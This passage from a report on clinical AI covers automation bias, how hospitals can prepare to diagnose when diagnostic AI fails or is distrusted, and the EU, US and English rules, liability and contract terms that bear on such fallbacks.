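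A more sensitive threshold makes the AI flag more cases and miss fewer. In Grampian, the late check used the more sensitive of two settings. The stricter setting would have found one fewer cancer, with about ten fewer recalls and a somewhat smaller increase in workload. The setting is easy to change, but the reviews and recalls that follow take substantial work. A more sensitive threshold also won't catch a cancer that the software scores as clearly normal.

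Too many false alarms can also lead clinicians to stop using the tool. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief. Some endoscopists they interviewed said they had turned the software off because of false alarms.

Another way to reduce misses is to count a finding if either the radiologist or the AI reports it. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* applied this rule in uncertain cases. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% for unaided radiologists to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. The rule should raise sensitivity, but it cannot raise specificity, because it can add false alarms to the radiologist's but cannot remove any. Something else must have raised specificity, perhaps the AI's help with the other cases, so the study does not show what the rule achieves by itself.

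A forced pause makes the clinician wait, or give a reason, before accepting the AI's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which such friction changed how much people relied on AI, but some of it was on software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, which is very different from reading a scan. A ten-second pause on each of 10,000 examinations would add about 28 hours of work.

The extra seconds might not help. In Grampian, reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose films they reviewed within 30 seconds, but about 17% of those whose films took one to two minutes. This is probably because suspicious films take longer to judge, not because looking longer helps people find more cancer. Three of the 11 extra cancers were found in reviews of 30 seconds or less. A pause seems more likely to work if the clinician has a specific task, such as searching the unmarked half of an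 image, than if a button is just greyed out.

Training on planted errors would let clinicians practise on archived cases with deliberately wrong AI output. The best argument for it is that feedback is fast. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" in clinical work may not find out for years, but in training can find out at once. Planting errors in live cases would be dangerous unless somebody reliably corrected them before they affected a patient.

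People rely on AI less after seeing it make errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid to use the tool on further tasks, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% would lower the expected reward by 20 cents, so a six-cent drop in bids looks like a weak response. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may not have expected to match the success rate they had seen.

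The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could tell its good output from its bad. That ability matters more for clinicians, so training should mix wrong outputs with right ones and score how clinicians handle both. The quiz players' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, which is somewhat encouraging. Without a comparison group, though, easier questions in the later rounds might also explain the drop.

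A second program from another maker could catch cancers the first one misses if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy women. Both would miss 1% of cancers if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the clinic acted on a flag from either program, the share of healthy women flagged would rise from 10% to 14.5%, assuming the same 0.5 correlation for false alarms. The clinic would also have to pay for two licences and monitor two programs.

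The second program also affects the clinician's judgement. In the quiz tournament, teams answered before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. When a team was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were particularly prone to this. A clinician might similarly take one program's agreement as confirmation and dismiss the other program when it is right.

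A clinic could avoid some of this by showing the second program's output only when it differs from the clinician's recorded answer, as Grampian did with Mia. The clinician would then never see output that matched their own wrong answer. But the clinic would need a separate signal that the program had run.

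## How should a clinic prepare to work without the AI?

A second program can fail along with the first, so a clinic also needs a way to work with no program at all. A fallback procedure is the agreed and practised way of working while the AI is off or not trusted. To prepare one, a clinic:

1. lists every tool that affects a diagnosis
2. ranks the tools by how soon their absence would harm a patient
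3. writes a manual route for each
4. decides who may switch a tool off, and on what signal
5. sets minimum staffing
6. holds drills
7. plans how to restore service and recheck the cases handled around the failure.

Most official advice on these steps is about electronic health records, not AI. For AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), a task force of American teaching hospitals combined published studies with its members' experience. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government's health-technology office, is based on similar evidence. ASPR TRACIE's *Technical Assistance Request* (2025), from a federal service for emergency planners, lists 11 resources on downtime, mostly for radiology, and describes none of them as covering AI.

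The closest guidance for AI comes from Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which draws on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators. It recommends a substitute workflow for any clinical AI tool that goes offline, but found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use such tools.

Nobody seems to have compared patients' outcomes at clinics with and without a procedure for working without AI. The steps therefore rest mainly on expert judgement, although experiments and past failures support some of the details.

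This example applies the steps to an invented hospital, whose software checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team if it finds one. The hospital scans 12 patients a day for suspected stroke, and on average one of them has such a blockage. The time limits and thresholds are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own with its stroke doctors.

### Listing and ranking the tools

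Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that records each tool's purpose, intended users and accountable staff. They want every tool, including those supplied by vendors, to have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the software. They also want the hospital to name a successor when an owner leaves.

The inventory should also show which systems each tool depends on. AMC PSO published an account of a patient who came into hospital with a blood clot while the electronic health records were down. The outage had also disabled drug alerts, so a clinician who prescribed the blood thinner Coumadin got no warning that one of the patient's usual drugs would strengthen its effect. Blood tests were slow too, and the patient developed a bleed in the gut. An AI alert that depends on the records could be lost in the same way.

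One product may also do several jobs. OSF HealthCare, a hospital group in Illinois, uses stroke software called Rapid AI. The software sends images to neurologists' phones and estimates how much brain tissue a stroke has damaged or threatens, according to NPR Illinois' *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*. Arun Talkad, OSF's director of stroke care, said these estimates help doctors decide whether to treat patients who arrive as late as 12 hours into a stroke. A hospital that listed such a product only as an alert would have no other way ready to send the images or make the estimates.

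The next step is to rank the tools. Many American hospitals should already have a starting point, because federal health-privacy rules advise them to analyse how critical each application is, according to MedPro Group's *When the System Goes Down*. Joyce and colleagues rank risks by severity and likelihood, which makes sense when deciding whether to adopt a tool, but in an outage staff also need to know how quickly they must act. The rankings below are judgements and would differ between hospitals.

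| Tool | How soon its absence can harm a patient | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke alert | Minutes | Phone a doctor to read each scan at once |
| Worklist sorting for brain bleeds | Within an hour | Open all emergency head scans first |
| Report drafting | Hours, as unread images build up | Read urgent images first |
| Polyp detection | Rarely on the same day | Continue without it, or postpone if the patient can wait |
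| AI as second reader in breast screening | Days or weeks | Bring back the second human reader |

### The manual route for a stroke scan

Staff first have to learn that the software is down. At this hospital, a day without an alert is normal, so they can't tell from a lack of alerts that the software has failed. Two checks can solve this.

The first is a receipt for every scan, showing that the software analysed it and whether it found a blockage. The technologist who took the scan checks for the receipt. ONC counts an unacceptably slow system as downtime, so a late receipt should be treated as missing.

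The second check is a test scan. Every 30 minutes, a computer sends an old scan with a known blockage, labelled as a test, along the same path as a real one. If no alert arrives within five minutes, an alarm goes to the duty radiologist. The receipt can show that the software failed on one patient's scan, and the test can detect an outage before the next patient arrives.

Staff need a way to raise the alarm that doesn't depend on the failed system, and ONC recommends keeping downtime communications independent of the health-record system. AMC PSO describes a hospital where the main power line to the servers failed on a holiday weekend. Backup batteries hid the extent of the problem for about half an hour, and then the records and the communications network went down together. Staff could still reach each other through a messaging service that ran outside the hospital. A printed list of mobile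 numbers beside the scanner would give the stroke team a similar backup.

If a patient's receipt is missing, the calls go as follows.

| Minutes after the scan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technologist | Phones the duty radiologist and asks for an immediate reading |
| 7 | Technologist | If the radiologist is busy or doesn't answer, phones the backup reader |
| 15 | Whoever read the scan | Has phoned the stroke neurologist with the result, even if it is normal |
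| 16 | Neurologist | If nobody has called, phones the scanner room |

After the duty radiologist declares an outage, the technologist phones before the scan starts, which saves at least five minutes. The clinic should message all staff about what has stopped, what still works and when the next update will come. AMC PSO points out that the list of working systems can be as useful as the list of failed ones.

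Talkad said that a stroke destroys 1.9 million brain cells a minute, so a ten-minute delay would destroy 19 million. This is a strong reason for a short time limit, but a radiologist who rushes may miss the blockage. The hospital could time its own radiologists on old scans and set the limit at the shortest time in which nearly all of them can read a scan without losing accuracy.

If the neurologist normally gets images through the vendor's app, an outage may cut off the images as well as the alert, so the neurologist also needs separate access to the image archive. A rural hospital with no neurologist needs a named partner to read its scans and accept its patients. For patients who arrive late, the stroke team should agree in advance how to decide on treatment without the software's measurements.

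A time limit for doctors to read scans is also useful when the software is working, because it misses some blockages even then. If a doctor already reads the scan of every patient with a suspected stroke promptly, an outage changes much less.

### Who may switch the tool off

Some health systems, including Parkview Health, now design the off switch before they launch an AI tool (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). This lets staff find out beforehand what else the switch turns off. At the stroke hospital, for example, the switch should stop the alerts without cutting off the neurologist's images.

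The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) argues that a hospital's AI oversight group needs real authority to say no and should meet often. A committee can't respond overnight, so the duty radiologist should be able to suspend the stroke software without anyone else's approval. Turning it back on should require both of its owners and someone from the oversight group, because restoring it too soon could repeat the original harm, while wrongly suspending it for a night means slower readings for a few patients. Joyce and colleagues also advise keeping the people who oversee a tool separate, where possible, from those who run it.

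Some signals justify switching the software off at once, such as a vendor's warning of a serious fault or an alert attached to the wrong patient. Other signals justify it only when they pass a threshold. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting these thresholds before launch but don't suggest values. The right values depend on how often the hospital sees the disease.

Suppose the stroke hospital sees seven patients a week with a blocked artery, and the software normally misses 10% of blockages. The table compares two rules for suspending the software.

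| Suspend after | Chance of a needless suspension in a normal week | Chance of suspension in a week when the software misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 misses in a week | 15% | 84% |
| 3 misses in a week | 3% | 58% |

The stricter rule would suspend normally working software about eight times a year, and the looser one about once. A sensible compromise would be to review the scans the same day after two misses and suspend the software after three. Either rule works only if someone compares the radiologists' findings with the alerts every week.

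### When the tool is running but nobody trusts it

If the hospital no longer trusts a tool that is still running, the fallback procedure has to deal with both its new output and its past results, because the errors probably began before anyone noticed them. This differs from an outage, when the tool produces nothing and the hospital can usually work out when it stopped.

Because of automation bias, the hospital should hide the output, not just ask staff to ignore it. The software can keep running in the background so that its owners can compare its results with the radiologists' readings and find the fault.

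After finding a fault, a hospital needs to review past results back to the last date on which it has good evidence that the software was working. Suppose the stroke hospital updated its scanner on 1 June and found on 21 June that the software had been missing blockages since the update. In those 20 days it scanned 240 patients, and about 220 had no alert. If nobody knew the cause, and the last audit to show the software working was in March, the review would have to go back to March.

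A quick search of the reports can find cases in which a radiologist described a blocked artery but the software sent no alert. To find blockages that both missed, a radiologist must reread the scans with no alert and no reported blockage, without seeing the software's result or the first report. At five minutes each, 220 scans would take about 18 hours. The 20 or so scans with alerts also need checking, because a false alarm may have led to an unnecessary transfer.

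How much the review helps patients depends on the disease. Three weeks after a stroke, it is too late to save the brain tissue, though the patient may still need different treatment to prevent another stroke. A breast cancer that the software missed three weeks ago is still there, and treatment now may work nearly as well. So breast screening should come near the top of the list for reviewing past results, even though it comes near the bottom of the list for outages.

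### Minimum staffing

For the stroke software, minimum staffing means that someone who can read the scan within the time limit is always available. The workload is small, since twelve scans a day at ten minutes each take two hours. But the only radiologist on duty at night may be busy with another patient, so the procedure needs a named backup.

According to Ellen Sun, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, radiologists who work after hours are more likely to face an outage, partly because planned software maintenance can go wrong, and they have fewer colleagues to help. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports her talk on planning for downtime, which she gave to emergency radiologists in April 2026.

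When an AI tool handles many cases, a clinic usually needs only enough staff to cover the urgent ones during an outage. At the X-ray desk described earlier, 72 images arrive each hour and one radiologist can read 48 without AI. If 20 of the 72 are urgent, the radiologist can read all of those and 28 of the others. The department can call in a second radiologist if the outage lasts more than an hour or two. This is much cheaper than permanently employing enough radiologists to read all 72, but it works only if someone can pick out the urgent images without the AI.

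### Drills

AMC PSO recommends holding drills on different shifts and on both workdays and weekends. CRICO's *EHR Downtime* summarizes this guidance for clinicians and advises them to contact the team in charge if their usual shifts never have a drill. ONC recommends testing staff on downtime procedures as well as training them.

Aspirus Health, an American hospital group, ran five regional exercises in which staff talked through a computer failure. According to *When systems go dark* in Becker's Hospital Review, the exercises showed that many staff had never practised with paper records and that single copies of forms were not enough. This is good evidence that drills expose gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show that they improve patients' outcomes.

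The stroke hospital could test whether anyone answers the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, which a talk-through can't show, by sending a labelled test scan at that hour and withholding its receipt. It would record how long staff took to notice, to reach a reader and to get a correct reading. Another drill would return a wrong result for the test scan, to check whether the radiologist knows how to suspend the software. Alerts for real patients can continue during either drill, provided a second reader is on hand.

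### Restoring service and tracing missed alerts

AMC PSO advises staff to begin recovery as soon as the downtime starts. For radiology, Sun recommends a central log of the examinations, who read them, any critical findings, and when radiologists told the doctors who ordered the scans. Without this log, nobody can tell afterwards which patients' scans were read promptly.

When the stroke software comes back online, the people responsible for it should send it several old scans, some with blockages and some without, and check that each alert reaches the right phone with the right patient's name. The software may also process the scans it missed and send a burst of late alerts, so each alert should show when the scan was taken.

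Staff then trace the missed alerts. Some scans may never have reached the software, as happened in Grampian, and the software's log would omit them, so staff start with the scanner's own list of patients. The list should cover every scan since the last successful test. If the software passed a test at 02:00 and failed one at 02:30, a scan taken at 02:10 may not have been analysed, even though nobody knew of a problem then.

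For each patient, someone checks the log to confirm that a person read the scan promptly and that the neurologist was called. If either is missing, a radiologist reads the scan immediately, because doctors can treat some strokes many hours after they begin. The restored software then analyses all the scans from the outage, and a radiologist rereads any that it flags but the first reader called normal.

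Frequent tests make tracing scans much easier. With a test every 30 minutes, staff have to trace only the scans from about the last half hour before the alarm. If they became suspicious only after three days without an alert, they would have to trace 36 scans, about three of them with a blocked artery.

Staff also need a way to report harm while the computers are down. AMC PSO's guidance describes an eight-hour outage at one hospital, after which managers took three days to learn that a patient had received the wrong drug. The outage had also affected the reporting system, and there was no paper form. At Duke Health, staff can mark an ordinary safety report as involving AI, which brings an AI specialist into the review. Joyce and colleagues note that patients often don't know that AI was used in their care, so they are unlikely to report its errors.

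ONC recommends an in-depth review of any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours. That threshold is too long for a stroke alert system, where a 20-minute outage is also worth reviewing if it delayed even one patient's treatment.

### Keeping clinicians able to work without the tool

A manual backup is useful only if the staff using it can still make the diagnosis. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

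Clinicians can practise diagnosing without the AI. An endoscopist can work some sessions with the polyp detector off. A radiologist can record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which gives practice on every case while the patient still benefits from the tool. For strokes, holding back the AI's result could delay an alert, so it is safer to practise on old scans. Nobody has established how much practice is enough.

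In the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend that clinics monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI. This was one of six statements that experts voted on, each of which won at least 90% agreement. If results get worse, Mori and colleagues suggest that a clinic consider withdrawing the AI. They also suggest that a period without it may be necessary to see how it has affected endoscopists' own ability.

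All six statements are expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. Mori and colleagues found no study of whether training improves how endoscopists work with AI. The curriculum also doesn't set a number of sessions without AI.

The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether to introduce AI at the start of training or later, because evidence is lacking. However, one of its statements requires anyone who uses AI to have basic competence in endoscopy, which suggests that trainees should start without it. Whenever a clinic introduces AI, it can assess trainees without it at fixed stages, and should do so before they work unsupervised.

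Aviation has faced the same problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But according to the research cited earlier, automation weakens pilots' grasp of a situation more than their manual skills. If the same is true of clinicians, their practice should include whole cases, where they decide what to look for and what the findings mean. Some cases should include wrong AI output for them to detect. The pilot research doesn't show how much practice prevents this decline, and clinicians may need a different amount.

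### How many colonoscopies it takes to detect a loss

Monitoring the ADR sounds simple, but it takes a lot of colonoscopies. Let p₁ be the unassisted rate before the clinic adopts AI and p₂ the unassisted rate afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of unassisted colonoscopies needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

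Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as happened in Poland, would take about 820 colonoscopies in each period (7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036). A group of endoscopists would need more, because they differ from one another.

One endoscopist can rarely do that many. The 19 in the Polish study averaged 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI arrived. At that pace, one of them would need almost five years to reach 820. If that endoscopist then did only one colonoscopy in ten without AI, the second period would last almost 50 years. All 19 together could complete the second period in just over two and a half years.

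Smaller samples can be misleading. An endoscopist whose true adenoma detection rate (ADR) is 28.4% can, by chance, find adenomas in about 20 to 37 of 100 patients, so a result of 22 would not prove that the endoscopist had lost skill. A clinic should use the ADR only to judge its endoscopists as a group over a long period.

Testing individual endoscopists on videos with known polyps is more practical, because every polyp gives some information about their skill, whereas most real patients have no adenoma to find. A video can't show whether the endoscopist would have brought the polyp into view, so a colleague should also watch some live procedures. The clinic needs to give the first test before it starts using the AI, so that it has a baseline for later results.

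### What the preparation costs

Doctors who practise without a helpful tool will miss some disease that it would have helped them find. At the Veterans hospitals, the polyp detector raised the ADR by about five percentage points compared with the control sites. A clinic that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the tool off for 100 of them would find adenomas in about five fewer patients. Most of those adenomas would not have become cancer, but some could have.

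Practice would make up for this if it kept the clinic's endoscopists sharp enough to find adenomas in at least five more patients during the other 900 colonoscopies than they would without it. That would be a difference in ADR of a little over half a percentage point. No study shows whether practice has that effect. The clinic could reduce the loss by keeping the tool on for high-risk patients, but its unassisted ADR would then come from lower-risk patients and would no longer be comparable with earlier figures.

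Sessions without AI can also be slower. If a radiologist worked one hour in ten without AI drafts, their output of X-ray reports would fall by about 1.6%, assuming the average gain in the Northwestern study, or by 4%, assuming the larger gain that one radiologist there reported. Even a loss of this size would be difficult for a department that has already matched its staffing to the faster speed.

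Spare staff are probably the largest expense, but hospitals can share them. Suppose four hospitals like the one in the example use the same stroke software and it fails at all four. Together they would have 48 scans a day, or two an hour. A single backup reader who takes ten minutes per scan would be busy a third of the time, so about a third of patients would have to wait. With two readers, only about one patient in 20 would have to wait. Two shared readers are much cheaper than a separate backup at each hospital. The arrangement would not work for X-ray reporting, where a single hospital can fall behind by 24 images an hour.

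Other parts of the preparation cost little, including the phone list, the receipts, the test scans and practice on old cases. A small clinic that can't afford a backup reader can still do all of these. It can also arrange in advance to send suspected stroke patients elsewhere when the software is down and nobody can read their scans in time.

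## Who is responsible for making sure a fallback exists?

A clinic that takes these steps mostly does so by choice. The main rules on medical AI in the European Union, the United States and England cover how companies build and sell the tools and, to a lesser extent, how hospitals supervise them. None of the rules described below requires anyone to show that clinicians can still diagnose well without the AI. In practice, the hospital has to make sure a fallback exists, because only it decides who is on duty and what they practise.

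### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this class includes AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under the EU's device regulations, and leaves out only a narrow group that makers may certify themselves. The Act sets separate duties for the provider, usually the company that makes the tool, and the deployer, here the hospital.

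The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker must enable those people to understand the tool's limits, notice malfunctions, overrule its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Knowing about automation bias is weak protection against it. In the trial of corrupted language-model advice, physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias well enough. Until such a standard exists, a maker may be able to comply by describing its safeguards without measuring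 whether they work.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for mammograms.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires tools to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to faults. It says robustness "may" include backup plans, but doesn't require them, and the backups it describes are for the tool. A second server in another building could qualify and would keep a stroke alert running after a hardware failure, but a faulty update would probably reach both servers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

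The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the tool as the maker's instructions describe. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the tool.

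The law can therefore require a hospital to stop using its diagnostic AI, but it doesn't specify how the hospital should diagnose patients afterwards. Suppose the stroke hospital finds on a Friday evening that its software is missing blockages. Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend the software, but the hospital must work out for itself who will read that night's scans.

Hospitals must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found for two or three years. The article also requires the period to be appropriate to the tool's purpose, so a screening service has good reason to keep its logs much longer.

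### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the dates

These duties don't yet apply to diagnostic devices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The hospital's duties start on the same day, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

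Many existing tools will have even longer to comply. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by a separate deadline in August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Public hospitals may count as public authorities in some countries but not in others.

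Device makers had wanted more than a delay. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for regulating AI through the device regulations alone, because device assessors already judge products in their clinical context. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replied that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties attached to it, and that the replacement rules had no guaranteed date or scope. This objection seems right about timing, and MedTech Europe itself calls the risk during the transition real.

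The final law kept medical devices under the Act, with a compromise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new paragraph that allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law protects people at least as well. The European Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. It could therefore reduce the maker's duties on oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15), but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

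The debate is now about a revision of the device regulations. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove AI requirements that duplicate device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the member states. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome.

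### What American rules cover

In the United States, the FDA reviews diagnostic AI as a medical device. Makers of software that marks lesions often submit a study in which clinicians read the same images with and without it. Such a study measures how clinicians perform unassisted before they have come to rely on the tool. The FDA has no general requirement that makers report separately how clinicians perform on the cases the tool gets wrong, or test them without it after a year of use.

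A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software from review if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. It must also work from ordinary medical information, support a clinician's decision, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. Polyp detectors and stroke alerts analyse images, so they still count as devices. A program that suggests diagnoses from a written case history may be exempt.

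FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes the guidance as non-binding and concludes that software is probably exempt if it offers options and makes its reasoning clear enough to evaluate. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without review.

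The FDA does take automation bias into account in the guidance. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers and health staff, the agency thinks software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth condition, because clinicians have no time to check its reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA also recommends that makers disclose their validation results and known limitations, and that the software's output flag missing or odd inputs. But in the guidance, the FDA doesn't ask for evidence of how clinicians perform when the software is wrong or off.

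The exemption therefore depends on clinicians' ability to catch the software's mistakes, which nobody has to measure. Exempt software relies most on this ability because it gets the least official scrutiny. A clinician who has lost the ability to diagnose alone, or never had it, can read the program's explanation and still miss a mistake.

Hospitals have some duties of their own, but these mostly concern health records. Federal privacy rules require an emergency plan meant mainly to keep electronic patient data secure. To avoid a cut in their Medicare payments, hospitals must also confirm each year that they have assessed themselves against the government's safety guides for health records, which include the contingency-planning checklist described earlier. A hospital that finds it follows few of the recommended practices can still truthfully confirm that it did the assessment.

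The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends monitoring AI tools and reporting safety events, but it is voluntary for hospitals.

### English safety standards

Two English clinical-safety standards for health software in general come closer to requiring a fallback. DCB0129 applies to the software's maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs it. The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. Each must also keep a log of hazards, judge how likely and severe they are, decide how to control them, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

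For a stroke alert, an obvious hazard is that the software stops and nobody notices. The hospital might rate this as severe and list the test scans, the phone calls and the receipt for every scan as controls. Before the software went live, the officer would have to judge whether those controls were good enough.

The standards set out a process, so the result depends on how well people carry it out. A log whose only entry is "staff revert to manual reading" may look complete even if no radiologist is free at night. The standards also don't specify how many drills to run or how well staff must perform without the AI.

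### What malpractice law encourages

American malpractice law generally holds the physician responsible for a diagnosis whether or not AI was involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals sometimes share the liability, but software companies rarely face much legal risk. Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall University law professor who studies malpractice, told AJMC that he expects the companies to be well placed to protect themselves.

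Experiments on jurors suggest that liability may encourage physicians to go along with the AI's findings rather than check them carefully. In a 2025 study that AJMC describes, people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or a cancer if an AI program had flagged the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people think AI is more accurate than it is.

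The risk of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they believe the flags are wrong. If they overrule a flag that turns out to be right, the record will show that they had a warning. Accepting a false flag puts a healthy patient through unnecessary tests but is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. At Grampian, reviewers dismissed nearly all of the AI's extra flags. Reviewers worried mainly about lawsuits might have recalled most of the women whose scans were flagged.

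Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In Grampian, fewer than 1% of the AI's extra flags led to a diagnosis of cancer at the time. A juror who heard only about the one missed cancer, and not this figure, would not see that dismissing a flag was usually reasonable. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure their tools' error rates locally.

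AJMC reports that in a second study, published in *Nature Health*, jurors were more likely to find that a radiologist had met the standard of care if the radiologist had read a CT scan once without AI and then again with it. Committing to an answer before using AI also protects the radiologist's independent judgement, so there is both a legal and a safety reason to read scans in this order.

AJMC's account gives no figures for either study, so the size of these effects is unclear from it. People judging a short invented case also don't hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. The experiments are better evidence of how the public sees AI than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

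None of the juror experiments described here involved an outage. The usual legal test is what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done in similar circumstances, and the AI's absence would be one of those circumstances. A hospital that had practised a fallback procedure would presumably be easier to defend than one that had known for years its software could fail but made no plan.

### Reporting errors and outages

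American hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. Reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody is voluntary. If a stroke alert fails for an hour when no stroke patient arrives, the hospital can fix it and tell no one, even though the same fault may soon affect other hospitals. These reporting rules don't cover software that is exempt from device law.

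The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to report serious incidents at once. These include malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health. A missed alert could therefore count even though a clinician made the final decision, but the hospital can report it only after somebody connects the harm to the software.

In August 2026 ECRI, the American patient-safety organisation, extended its confidential reporting network to AI. The network accepts reports of near misses as well as errors and malfunctions, and covers AI tools in general as well as medical devices (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). This fills part of the gap, since hospitals can report a harmless failure or a fault in exempt software.

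ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) said that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a care decision. Another 35% were unsure. These figures are not error rates for diagnostic AI, because the tools respondents encountered most often were programs that write up consultations, and because leaders only know about mistakes that somebody has noticed and passed on.

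### What a hospital can put in a contract

Where the law sets no requirements, a hospital can still make some demands of its vendor. Most contracts for online software promise a level of uptime, the share of time the service works. Even high percentages can allow long outages. The table applies them to the X-ray desk described earlier, which falls behind by 24 images an hour without AI and catches up by eight an hour once the AI returns. It assumes that the whole year's permitted downtime comes in a single outage.

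| Promised uptime over a year | Downtime allowed | X-rays unread when the AI returns | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | 2,100 | 11 days |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 1,050 | 5½ days |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 210 | 26 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 21 | 2½ hours |

The hospital should therefore also ask for a limit on the length of any single outage. The contract should count late results as downtime, and planned maintenance too, or at least require the vendor to schedule maintenance for quiet hours. A vendor that breaks its promise usually compensates the hospital by reducing its fee, so the hospital still needs another way to get X-rays read during an outage.

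Notice of updates matters as much as uptime. The vendor should announce each new version early enough for the hospital to test it on past cases. The hospital needs the right to go back to the previous version if the new one does worse. A long notice period would be dangerous for urgent security fixes, so the contract could let the vendor install them at once but require it to explain afterwards what changed.

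An exit period requires the vendor to keep the service running for a set time after either side ends the contract. Its length should depend on how long the hospital needs to find another tool or replace the staff it has lost. A breast screening service that had replaced its second readers with AI could hardly recruit radiologists in 30 days, so a year would be more realistic.

No contract term would have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026, when its developer suspended it after a government order. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier for obeying such an order, and an exit period does not help if the vendor has gone bankrupt. Small clinics also have little bargaining power, though several could negotiate together.

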